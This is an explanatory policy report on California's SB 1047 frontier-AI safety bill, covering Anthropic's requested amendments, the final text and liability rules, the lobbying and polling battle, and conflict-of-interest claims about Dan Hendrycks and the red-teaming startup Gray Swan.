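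Anthropic agreed with what it called the bill's "safety core". It thought large developers should have safety and security protocols, be honest with the public about them, and have a reason to make them work. It objected to the state judging the protocols' contents before anything had gone wrong. The company's leaders had spent months drafting a similar policy, but the first product launch under it exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that state officials, who had never built such models, would require the wrong precautions.

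Anthropic proposed a system of deterrence instead. Companies would write their own protocols, and if a defect in one contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability even if someone else had carried out the attack. Anthropic argued that courts wouldn't hold a laptop manufacturer responsible for a terrorist's use of its product, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

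Its six main requests were:

- Before any harm, let the state act only against companies that failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, companies that made materially false statements about one, and imminent catastrophic risks.
- After a catastrophe, count the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the company had taken "reasonable care".
- Abolish the Frontier Model Division, and let the existing Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds for covered models.
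- Delete the price rules, which had nothing to do with catastrophes.
- Delete the customer checks for cloud companies, which duplicated federal requirements.
- Protect whistleblowers only when they reported false statements about a protocol or a failure to follow it. Anthropic feared that broader protection would lead to leaks of intellectual property.

The other nine requests were narrower. Anthropic wanted the bill to require less exact testing plans, because a training run can last months and a company can't specify every test before the run starts. It also warned that the bill might prevent outside testers from examining a model until someone had tested it. It asked the legislature to remove the perjury clause, to exclude American military and intelligence operations from the definition of critical harm, and to delete that definition's catch-all for "other grave harms".

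Developers would publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the Division, and contractors would have no whistleblower duties. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model would become its developer only after spending $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Courts would order companies to lock up a dangerous model's weights rather than delete them. Companies would have 15 days to report a safety incident, up from 72 hours.

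### What the legislature granted

The committee passed the amended bill on 15 August. According to BillSponsor, the Assembly adopted the committee's changes on 19 August and amended the bill again on the floor three days later. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the first set of changes and gives a reason for most of them.

The table compares Anthropic's requests with the final text.

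| Anthropic's request | Result | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm | In part | Fines only after harm or an imminent threat; court orders possible for any violation |
| Count protocol quality toward reasonable care | Granted | One of four factors, "relevant but not conclusive" |
| Abolish the Division | In part | Division gone, but the agency could lower the computing thresholds as well as raise them, and regulate audits |
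| Delete the price rules | Granted | Deleted |
| Delete the cloud customer checks | Refused | Kept |
| Narrow whistleblower protection | Refused | Still covered reports about any dangerous AI model |
| Less exact testing plans | In part | Specific tests recorded before release, not before training |
| Fix the outside-testing catch-22 | Granted | "Reasonable evaluation" allowed before the developer's own assessment |
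| Remove perjury | Granted | Signed "statement of compliance" |
| Narrow the definition of critical harm | Refused | Catch-all kept, no military exclusion |
| Publish redacted protocols | Granted | Published, with a copy to the Attorney General |
| Free contractors from whistleblower duties | In part | Fewer duties, but still no retaliation |
| $10 million or 10% test for fine-tuning | In part | $10 million, plus a minimum number of operations |
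| Lock up weights instead of deleting them | In part | No mention of either remedy |
| 15 days to report incidents | Refused | 72 hours |

The legislature therefore granted five of Anthropic's requests in full and six in part, and refused four. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that "a good fraction" of the requests had been adopted, some in a different form.

Calvin's list includes every granted change except the one on outside testing, so the listed changes came from the committee. The floor amendments are harder to identify, but they may have included the outside-testing change, an exception for developers whose federal contracts conflicted with the bill, and an earlier start for audits, since all three are in the final text but not in his list.

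### One cyberattack under the July and August texts

Suppose a company trains a covered model using $159 million of computing, the cost estimated earlier for 10^26 operations. It skips a cybersecurity test that its own protocol requires and releases the model. In late 2026, criminals use the model to get precise instructions for attacking an electric utility, and the attack does $600 million of damage. This is a critical harm under both versions of the bill because the damage exceeds $500 million.

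Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sued over the skipped test before anyone attacked the utility. The maximum fine for a first violation, about $16 million in this case, applied even if the violation had hurt no one. In August, Wiener limited these fines to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety.

| | July text | Final text |
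|---|---|---|
| Fine before the attack | Up to $16 million for any violation | None, unless the violation poses an imminent threat |
| Court order before the attack | Only if the model poses an imminent threat | Possible for any violation |
| Fine after the attack | Up to $16 million for any violation | Up to $16 million if the violation caused the damage |

The legislature limited fines more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state act against a company that didn't follow its own protocol, even before any harm. Under the final text, a company that skipped a test required by its protocol would pay no fine unless an attack occurred or was imminent. Even then, the state would have to show that the violation caused the damage. It could probably do so if the test would have revealed the weakness that allowed the attack, but not if the company's only violation was a late annual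 review.

The rule on court orders moved in the opposite direction. Under the July version, a judge could have ordered a company to change, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The August amendments removed that condition, along with the references to shutdown and deletion. The Attorney General could therefore have asked a judge to make the company run the missing test. Calvin said this brought the bill closer to existing California law, under which a judge grants an injunction only to prevent irreparable injury.

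A $16 million fine is less than 3% of the damage in this example. The state could also have sought monetary damages, which neither version capped, so the company could have lost far more in damages than in fines.

### Reasonable assurance and reasonable care

The July version of the bill required a company's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the company would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the bill, this didn't mean certainty, but compliance still depended mainly on the strength of the evidence about the model. In August the standard became "reasonable care", which Calvin defined as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. This is the usual test in negligence law, and it concerns the company's conduct.

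One common way to judge care is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. If the skipped test cost $2 million and would have reduced the chance of the attack by one percentage point, its expected benefit was

1% × $600 million = $6 million

and skipping it looks careless. A court would also have considered the bill's four factors: how good the protocol was, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company investigated and managed the risks.

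The company in the example would have trouble under either standard. The change would matter more to a company that ran every test a careful developer would run and was then surprised by a new kind of attack. The state could argue under the July text that the tests had never provided enough assurance, but the company could answer under the August text that nobody in its position would have done more.

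The difference might have been small in practice. The July text already used "reasonable" for many of its required safeguards. Both versions also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, even if its developer had been careful.

Other changes in wording could have decided the case. In July, a developer was responsible for harm its model "caused or enabled", but in August this became "caused or materially enabled". So the company would not have been responsible if the criminals could have carried out the attack just as easily without the model. Calvin said ordinary tort law already worked this way. But the exception for public information narrowed to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find, so it wouldn't have helped a company whose model pieced together an attack from obscure engineering papers.

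Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the sponsors wanted familiar legal terms partly to remind companies of duties they already had. He thought many people in the industry wrongly believed that nobody could sue them over software. He gave the example of a future Llama model from Meta that could easily find unknown flaws in critical infrastructure. If Meta released it with a guardrail that anyone could cheaply remove, he said, it should not be able to disclaim all responsibility for a foreseeable attack.

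### Perjury and false statements

Under the July text, a company's chief technology officer would have committed perjury by certifying that the company complied with the bill while knowing that staff had skipped a required test. The final text instead required a signed statement of compliance and created no new crime. Calvin said existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies would apply.

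Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) and Tech Policy Press both reported that civil penalties had replaced criminal ones. That overstates the remaining civil penalties, because the bill's main fine applied only after harm or an imminent threat, and a false statement alone would not have triggered it.

The perjury clause had also been less dangerous to developers than some opponents claimed. Calvin complained about warnings that the bill would send startup founders to prison, when perjury requires a deliberate lie and the bill didn't cover startups training cheaper models. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) also lists the meaning of perjury among the points opponents misrepresented.

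### The $10 million fine-tuning test

If the criminals had used a version of the model that another company had fine-tuned, the first question would be which company was its developer. Under the July version of the bill, the second company counted as the developer if its fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The August version also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million.

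At first the new test would have changed very little. On the chip speed assumed earlier, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 24 million chip-hours. The dollar test would have exempted someone only if computing cost less than

$10 million ÷ 23.8 million chip-hours ≈ $0.42 per chip-hour

That is well below the $1 and $2 prices in the earlier examples, so the test mattered more as protection against later changes. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the number of operations from 2027 but, as Calvin stressed, not the dollar figure. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million buys about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and a startup that used fewer would have been exempt whatever the agency did.

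For very expensive models, Anthropic's formula would have kept the original developer responsible for more of the versions made by others. If a model cost $1 billion, the second company would have become the developer only after spending $100 million.

The amendment also seems to have contained a drafting mistake. The final text defined a fine-tuned "derivative" as a copy that someone had spent more than $10 million fine-tuning. Under a literal reading, a copy that criminals fine-tuned for $1,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, and 80,000 Hours explained in its summary of the bill that the original developer remained responsible in such cases. If criminals had used such a copy in an attack, a court could still have found that the original model materially enabled it.

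### What remained of oversight

Without the Frontier Model Division, the company would send its compliance documents directly to the Attorney General, and no specialist office would review them. But the company would now have to publish redacted versions of its protocol and audit report. Outside researchers might have spotted a weak protocol before the attack, and the utility's lawyers could have read the published documents afterward.

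The Government Operations Agency took over the computing thresholds, safety guidance and rules for auditors. The Board of Frontier Models, which would approve the agency's decisions, grew from five members to nine, with new seats for experts in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The amendments made audits stricter. Audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028, so the final text, unlike the July text, required one in the year of the attack. The agency would issue binding rules for auditors, whereas the Division could only have offered guidance, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could be fined. An auditor who discovered the skipped test would have had to report it but couldn't have blocked the model's release. But the agency's rules weren't due until January 2027, so the first audits might have taken place without them.

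An engineer who told the Attorney General about the skipped test would have been protected under both versions of the bill and under Anthropic's proposal. If the protocol had never required the test, the engineer would have been reporting a dangerous model at a company that had followed its protocol. The bill protected such a report even if the company had broken no law, but Anthropic's proposal would not have.

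The August amendments reduced the burden on contractors by letting them use the developer's internal reporting process instead of setting up their own. The Labor Commissioner could still receive reports but could no longer sue under the bill.

### Anthropic, other companies and the budget

Anthropic's influence is clearest where the amendments match details in its letter, such as the $10 million figure, the choice of the Government Operations Agency and the publication of redacted protocols. Wiener told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the amendments took the company's concerns into account. He also said in a statement that he had addressed the "core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

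Some of the amendments that match Anthropic's requests have other explanations. The July text already required the Division to draft jury instructions for comparing a company's protocol with those of similar developers. Once Wiener cut the Division from the bill, that comparison had to go elsewhere in the text, regardless of Anthropic's requests.

Other companies and developers also asked for changes. Calvin wrote that startups and larger companies had warned of unintended consequences from the price rules, and he presented the fine-tuning test as protection for open-source developers. Particular amendments are harder to connect to the largest opponents. ThePrint reported that Meta said the bill would make California unfavorable to AI development, and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI. Amending a state bill could not have satisfied OpenAI's objection.

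Calvin also cited the budget, telling 80,000 Hours that California had its worst deficit "in ages" in nominal terms, which gave Wiener a reason to cut costs while the bill was in the Appropriations Committee. This could help explain why the Division was removed, although the long-term saving may have been modest because the July text allowed the Division to charge fees to cover its costs. The deficit doesn't explain the move to reasonable care or the fine-tuning test, neither of which would have saved the state much money. Pressure from Anthropic and the rest of the industry is the more likely cause of those changes.

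### Reactions to the new text

Calvin accepted the amendments on the sponsors' behalf and said the bill had improved since Wiener introduced it. He thought it was fair to ask whether a state could find the money and technical staff to run the Division well, and he gave Anthropic some credit for engaging in detail. He was frustrated that opposition seemed to grow louder as Wiener made concessions.

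For people who wanted strong safety rules, the main losses were the specialist regulator and the power to fine a company before its model hurt anyone. Zeff reported that the amended bill gave the state government less power over AI labs. Under the final text, a company that skipped a test might never be penalized if its model happened to do no harm. Calvin saw an advantage in relying on liability, since people who doubted the risks could support a bill under which a company whose model did no harm would owe nothing. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, replied that testing and compliance would cost money even if the risks weren't real. Calvin agreed, but said the cost was small compared with that of training and likened it to buying insurance on a house.

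The amendments partly addressed Dean Ball's complaint in May that companies could face lawsuits before safety standards existed, since most fines would now apply only after actual harm occurred. His broader objection, that the bill regulated models rather than their uses, still applied.

The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) had written to Newsom opposing the bill on the day of the committee vote. Four days later, they acknowledged that the changes had added flexibility and clarity, but they still saw substantial problems with the bill's basic design.

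On 21 August, the day before the floor amendments, Anthropic (2024) sent Newsom a second letter, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He described the new version as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". He wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. The letter was not a formal endorsement.

Amodei thought the greatest benefit was making companies adopt protocols and be honest about them. Some developers still had none, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its tests. He also thought that tying liability to the quality of a protocol would push companies to invest in safety research. He expected AI to allow serious misuse in cyberattacks and biology in as little as one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time.

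Amodei's main remaining worry was that the state could still intervene too early. Auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty of reasonable care, under rules written by the Government Operations Agency. If the agency handled this badly, auditors might neglect the most important safety measures. He also objected to the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred, though he considered it much narrower than the earlier enforcement powers. He repeated Anthropic's complaints about the provisions on customer checks, incident reporting and whistleblowers, but thought the burdens would be manageable if the state used its powers with restraint.

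Amodei partly blamed the bill's supporters for the opposition to it, writing that they had underrated the importance of avoiding unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". Anthropic was harsher in 2025, when it endorsed Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it said had "plagued" SB 1047.

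## The campaign for and against the bill

More than 150 companies, groups and individuals opposed SB 1047. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* cites a Senate tally in which opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one. Most polls found that more voters supported the bill than opposed it, though the answers depended heavily on how the pollster described the bill.

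### The sponsors' campaign

The sponsors had little time to speak at hearings. When Dan Hendrycks testified before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July, the rules allowed each side two main witnesses with about two minutes each. Everyone else could give only a name, an organization and a position, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). The sponsors made much of their case outside the Capitol by collecting endorsements. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action ran a campaign website for open letters and press releases.

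Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were the best-known scientists who supported the bill. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, also backed it. Other eminent scientists opposed it, including Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. The endorsements showed that serious researchers feared a catastrophe, though researchers disagreed about the bill.

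On 9 September, the day the bill reached Newsom, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged him in a letter to sign it. This letter was harder to dismiss because many signers were contradicting their own employers. The signers were still a tiny fraction of the people who worked at those companies.

More than 120 Hollywood figures, including Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda and J. J. Abrams, signed another letter later that month. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also wrote to Newsom, and the Los Angeles Times editorial board supported the bill. The actors brought publicity, though Dean Ball doubted that catastrophic risk motivated them.

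Elon Musk endorsed the bill on X in late August. Pluribus News called the endorsement tepid, and Politico noted in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) that Musk had once called Wiener an "utter scumbag". Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Musk excited him more than any other supporter, because opponents had portrayed the bill as an attempt by Democrats to stifle progress and nobody could accuse Musk of that. Alexander guessed that Hendrycks, who advised Musk's company xAI on safety, deserved much of the credit for the endorsement.

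He also thought the list of company opponents, which included OpenAI, Google and Meta, disproved a common accusation that large AI companies wanted the bill to shut out competitors. Their opposition is good evidence that they didn't want the bill, but a law can favor large companies even if they oppose it.

The bill's more radical supporters included Pause.ai, an activist group that endorsed it and organized protests at the offices of Meta and OpenAI, according to KQED. Its involvement probably did little to reassure people who already suspected that the sponsors wanted to stop AI development.

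### Lobbying money

Companies that lobby in California must report what they spend each quarter, but they don't have to break the total down by bill. CalMatters collected figures for July to September 2024, when the legislature finished its work and Newsom was deciding which bills to sign. The Action Fund's figure in the table comes from its federal tax return, so it covers a full year and may include lobbying in Washington.

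| Organization | Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | July–September 2024 | $10.7 million | More than 30 bills, plus state agencies |
| Amazon | July–September 2024 | Over $918,000 | All state lobbying |
| Meta | July–September 2024 | Nearly $366,000 | All state lobbying |
| CAIS Action Fund | All of 2024 | $501,237 | Fees to outside lobbyists |

Google's total looks overwhelming, but most of it had nothing to do with AI. The California Taxpayers Association received $2.75 million of it and the Computer and Communications Industry Association $7 million, and both ran advertisements against two bills that would have made technology companies pay for news. That leaves

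$10.7 million − $9.75 million = $0.95 million

for everything else Google lobbied on, including SB 1047. Wiener said the company's effort against his bill inside the Capitol "was not a tidal wave" and took place more on social media.

The Action Fund's fees averaged about $125,000 a quarter over the year, roughly a third of Meta's figure. The fund probably spent more than that in the summer, and it had only one main bill to spend the money on. The table leaves out the other two sponsors and the venture capital firms, so it doesn't show which side spent more on SB 1047.

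The opponents also had advantages not reflected in spending totals. KQED reported that OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in the spring of 2024. According to Politico, opponents hired prominent lobbying firms, some run by people with ties to Newsom. Ron Conway, an investor who had supported both Newsom and Wiener, also opposed the bill.

### The opponents and their arguments

Anjney Midha, a partner at the large venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said on a podcast in June that the bill would set a precedent for other states and damage innovation far beyond California. Wiener also expected California's rules to spread, but he saw that as a benefit. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute told Pluribus News that venture capitalists tend to gamble on large profits "at the expense of potential risk". This may explain why investors opposed the bill so strongly, but it doesn't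 address Midha's argument.

Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, spoke for startups. In July it hosted Wiener at an event where founders questioned him aggressively and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the AI research group Google Brain, made a surprise appearance to attack the bill. Ng wanted narrower measures, such as rules against deepfake pornography and watermarks on AI-generated material. The sponsors replied to the startups that the bill did not apply to anyone who spent less than $100 million training a model. This was a strong answer for companies building their own models but a weaker one for those building on someone else's, who could lose access if the original developer became more cautious.

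Among the trade groups, Chamber of Progress dismissed the bill as "based on science fiction fantasies". The California Chamber of Commerce objected mainly to unclear duties and legal liability. The sponsors replied to both that leading scientists took the dangers seriously and that the companies had already promised to run safety tests.

Google and Meta said the testing rules and the threat of enforcement would slow companies down and discourage them from sharing code. OpenAI wanted Congress to act instead, to avoid a patchwork of state laws, and warned that businesses might leave California, as Fortune (2024) reported. Leaving would not have exempted a company from the bill, which applied to any developer doing business in the state. OpenAI's argument for federal rules was better in principle, but Congress had no comparable bill close to passing. In his statement on the veto, which Roll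 Call (2024) quoted, Wiener said that companies' voluntary promises "are not enforceable" and that Congress remained paralyzed.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist with her own AI startup, says in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* that the bill "will cripple public sector and academic AI research", because universities depend on models that companies release openly. Democrats on the House Science Committee also argued, in a letter to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, that the bill would encourage developers to keep their best models closed and that open-source work would move elsewhere.

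Wiener answered that he had amended the bill for open-source developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) mentions two of the changes he cited, a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and a provision limiting key duties to models "controlled by the developer". These changes don't fully meet the objection, because someone could remove a model's safeguards for far less than $10 million and the company that released it might still be held responsible for the result. Lessig argued that the bill would help open models by making them safer, so developers would have less harm and liability to fear. He could be right about the people who use such models, but a company deciding whether to release one would still bear the extra risk.

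Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, also contacted state legislators personally before an important vote. Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco and is close to Newsom, then publicly opposed the bill, saying it would harm innovation. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice replied on the sponsors' behalf that California shouldn't accept the industry's claim that regulation and innovation conflict. Politico reported that many people in politics saw another motive, because Wiener was likely to compete with Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. That is speculation, and Pelosi's public argument was much the same as Lofgren's and Li's.

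A few critics thought the bill addressed the wrong dangers. Alex Hanna, head of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told KQED that legislators were too concerned with existential risk and should have dealt with discrimination, for instance by banning facial recognition in criminal investigations. SB 1047 didn't rule out a separate bill on discrimination, but a bill against AI discrimination failed in the same session, after a committee had narrowed it to employment.

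### Prison, kill switches and guarantees

Opponents warned that startup founders could go to prison under SB 1047. Until August, the bill did include a perjury penalty, but only for someone who knowingly lied to the state in a required certification.

Startups had more reason to worry before 5 June, when Wiener added the $100 million test and removed the rule that could have covered a cheap but capable model. The perjury warning was therefore badly misleading for most founders by July, when Wiener faced them at Y Combinator. It became outdated on 19 August, when the Assembly adopted the amendment that removed perjury from the bill.

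Open-source developers also had good reason to worry about the kill switch in the spring, when the bill's definition of a full shutdown could have covered copies of a model on other people's computers.

Wiener narrowed the definition on 5 June, and the Assembly privacy committee soon narrowed it further. The committee's staff wrote that downloaded models "will not contain an immutable kill switch". Li nevertheless made the claim in a Fortune article in early August. According to Alexander, members of Congress relied on the article in their letter, and Pelosi cited Li in her statement.

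The committee's staff also denied that the bill created a licensing system, but their denial was less clearly accurate for their own version. That version called for an auditor's certificate, which could have stopped a release in much the same way as a license. The July amendments removed the certificate.

The Chamber of Commerce was still misdescribing the bill after the veto. CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025) claims that SB 1047 would have made developers "guarantee that their models would never result in certain harms". No version of the bill required this. The closest was an early rule requiring developers to "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities, but a developer that couldn't do so only lost an exemption. The Chamber had better grounds for calling the bill a "moving target", since the legislature published ten amended versions in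 about five months.

### The polls

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulation, polled Californians several times. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59% in favor of the bill and 20% opposed in July, and its *Poll* found 65% in favor in early August. The sponsors and the Chamber of Commerce each had their own surveys.

| Pollster and date | Commissioned or run by | Sample | What the question mentioned | Support | Oppose |
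|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, 2024 | CAIS | California voters | Tests, safeguards and possible disasters | 77% | |
| AIPI, July | AIPI | Californians | Tests, liability and arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision, 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | A new agency, fines on startups and lost jobs | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, 13–14 September | AIPI with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | The bill's duties and arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |
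| YouGov, September | Economic Security Project Action | Registered voters nationwide | Almost the same as the CAIS poll | 78% | |

The CAIS question described a rule requiring companies to test powerful AI systems and add "reasonable safeguards" if the tests showed that a system could shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons. This fairly summarized the bill's purpose but omitted the costs and the opponents' case, so the 77% is mostly evidence that people like safety tests. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports on a national survey with nearly the same wording, and the same weakness, in which 80% wanted Newsom to sign.

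The opponents' poll question was worse. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, a 2024 memo by the pollster Adam Rosenblatt, includes the full question but not the client's name. Respondents first read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, which is more than half the number of payroll jobs in the state. They then read that SB 1047 would make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars if they didn't "implement orders from state bureaucrats".

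The July text allowed fines of that size, but only for developers of covered models, which cost over $100 million to train. It required developers only to consider the state's guidance. The poll question included no argument for the bill and no mention of safety tests or catastrophes. Its description of the bill as creating a new regulator was correct, but the Appropriations Committee voted to remove that regulator, the Frontier Model Division, three days after the poll ended.

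After criticism of the earlier polls, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote a new set of questions with Ball, who opposed the bill. In AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans were in favor. The result was close to that of AIPI's own July poll, which suggests that the earlier wording had not inflated support much.

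This is the best of the polls, though it mainly presented Ball's argument that the bill endangered open-source AI and competition, rather than the Chamber's that it would reduce jobs and investment. The supporters' lead also shrank from 37 points to 15 as people learned more about the dispute. After a fuller set of arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When the pollsters named prominent people and groups on each side, the figures were 48% and 33%. However, these later questions asked which side people agreed with, not whether they supported the bill.

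The two sides' polls also asked different questions about whether a state should regulate AI, so their results may not conflict. Rosenblatt found that 51% thought the federal government was the best place for AI policy, against 25% for the states. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% wanted only federal rules. A voter could reasonably prefer federal policy and still want California to lead if Congress did nothing.

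None of the polls measured how much voters cared. AIPI itself describes AI as less salient than other political issues, so Newsom could probably veto a popular bill without losing many votes.

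## The conflict-of-interest allegations

In July 2024, critics accused Dan Hendrycks of helping to write a bill that would bring customers to his company. Hendrycks directed CAIS and was the unpaid president of its Action Fund. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a startup that sold tools for testing AI models. Nine days after its launch, Gray Swan announced that he was giving up his shares. The critics had reason to think that companies covered by SB 1047 might buy Gray Swan's tools, but they produced no evidence that Hendrycks had shaped the bill for that purpose.

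### From launch to divestment

Gray Swan worked out of public view until 16 July 2024. In its launch notice, Gray Swan (2024) described itself as an AI safety and security company and announced two products, Shade and Cygnet. It said its leaders included two Carnegie Mellon University faculty members and "two founders of the Center for AI Safety," but did not mention SB 1047. Its website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor."

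People on X made the connection within a day. On Wednesday Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits were "more PWC type audits (did you actually do the stuff you said you did)" than judgments about whether a company's testing was good enough. He was referring to the accounting firm PwC. He added that Gray Swan had no intention or plan to offer the audits, and that as an advisor he took no part in any such work.

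Pirate Wires (2024) published its article on 19 July. (Gorrell's emailed copy is dated 19 June, which must be a mistake, since it mentions the launch.) The article argued that while CAIS's Action Fund was helping to write a bill that called for outside audits, Gray Swan was quietly building tools that companies would want once the bill became law. According to the article, Hendrycks could therefore profit from the bill, and he could gain power over the industry if his company's tools became the accepted way to judge whether a model was safe.

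Pirate Wires called Hendrycks's replies "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst." It argued that a firm like PwC could audit a developer only after someone had collected test data, which Shade could do. It also objected that he had called himself an advisor without mentioning that he was a co-founder, and that having no plan to sell audits was not a promise never to sell them.

The article carries two corrections. One concerned its claim that the Frontier Model Division could designate auditors, which was close to the June version of the bill but no longer true of the July version. The other concerned the order of events when CAIS created the Action Fund. Neither affected the central fact that Hendrycks had a stake in Gray Swan.

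On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) responded that it had no position on SB 1047, was not and would not become a compliance auditor, and had a business model "independent from the provisions of the bill." To avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict," it said, Hendrycks would divest his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid advisor without equity.

### The audits in each version

The allegation depends partly on what the bill required at the time, and the audit rule changed repeatedly.

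| Text | Outside audit | Starting |
|---|---|---|
| February to 5 June | Only "as appropriate" | No date |
| 20 June | Certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release | January 2028 |
| 3 July | Yearly audit, no state accreditation | January 2028 |
| Final | Yearly audit, with binding state rules for auditors | January 2026 |

The early versions of the bill, which the Action Fund helped write, had the weakest audit rule. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later made audits mandatory. If Hendrycks had wanted the bill to create an auditing business, the sponsors' draft was a poor way to do it. He could have lobbied the committee privately for the stricter rule, but nobody has produced evidence that he did.

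When Pirate Wires published its article, mandatory audits were more than three years away. The next amended version of the bill came on 19 August, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). It moved the start of mandatory audits to 2026, which would have brought auditors business two years sooner, but Gray Swan had already announced the divestment.

Hendrycks's comparison with PwC was accurate for part of the audit. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer to write its safety protocol clearly enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. Checking this resembles ordinary compliance work. But the auditor also had to assess compliance with the bill itself, which required the developer's testing procedure to take "reasonable care" in evaluating the model's dangers.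 An auditor could hardly assess that without judging whether the tests were any good. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech notes that auditors would also have had to report noncompliance and make recommendations.

### Would developers have bought the tools?

Gray Swan could have benefited from the bill without conducting audits. A developer could have used Shade to test its model, recorded the results, and hired another firm to audit them. In July, Gray Swan promised not to design its products to satisfy the bill's "auditing requirements," but the bill's separate testing requirements were the more likely source of business.

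Shade automatically looks for weaknesses in an AI system. Companies usually do this with red teams, people who attack a system to find out how it fails. Gray Swan said Shade could cover threats that human red teams could not find, and developers could run it repeatedly as they changed their products. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause a critical harm and to put safeguards in place before release. Shade would have been useful for testing whether automated attacks could get past those safeguards.

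It would have been only part of the testing, though. Getting a model to answer a forbidden question about a virus doesn't show that the answer would help anyone make a weapon. A developer would also need specialists in biology or cybersecurity to judge what the model could do. Gray Swan may have been able to help with some of this too. Pirate Wires reported that the company already had a contract worth about £129,000 with the British government, partly for "offensive cyber capability measurement," which involves testing for something close to one of the dangers in the bill.

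Cygnet had a weaker connection to the bill. It was a language model that Gray Swan had modified to resist attacks, and people could try it free or pay to use it in bulk. Gray Swan's *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet* describes it as a demonstration built on Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model with about 8 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model of that size would reach the bill's threshold only after training on

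10^26 ÷ (6 × 8 × 10^9) ≈ 2.1 × 10^15 tokens

or about 160 times the 13 trillion tokens in the leaked figure for GPT-4. Cygnet was therefore nowhere near being a covered model, and a company that used it would have had no testing duties to meet. A large developer might have paid for the technique behind it, but wouldn't have replaced its own best model with Cygnet.

The bill would also have applied to very few developers, probably for some years, because it covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train. In June committee staff put the threshold at roughly ten times the computing power of any existing model, but they didn't estimate how many companies would eventually cross it.

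A small number of customers can still matter a great deal to a startup. Suppose the bill eventually covered ten developers, and each spent an extra $500,000 a year on Gray Swan's tools because of it. That would bring in

10 × $500,000 = $5 million a year

or about 30 times the value of the British contract. For a developer, $500,000 is at most 0.5% of the cost of training one covered model. These figures are invented, but they show why the small number of covered companies doesn't settle the question in Hendrycks's favor.

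The bill did not require anyone to buy from Gray Swan. A developer could write its own tests or hire another firm, and the largest companies were already testing their models. Gray Swan could have benefited only from the additional testing SB 1047 caused, and it would have had to compete for that work.

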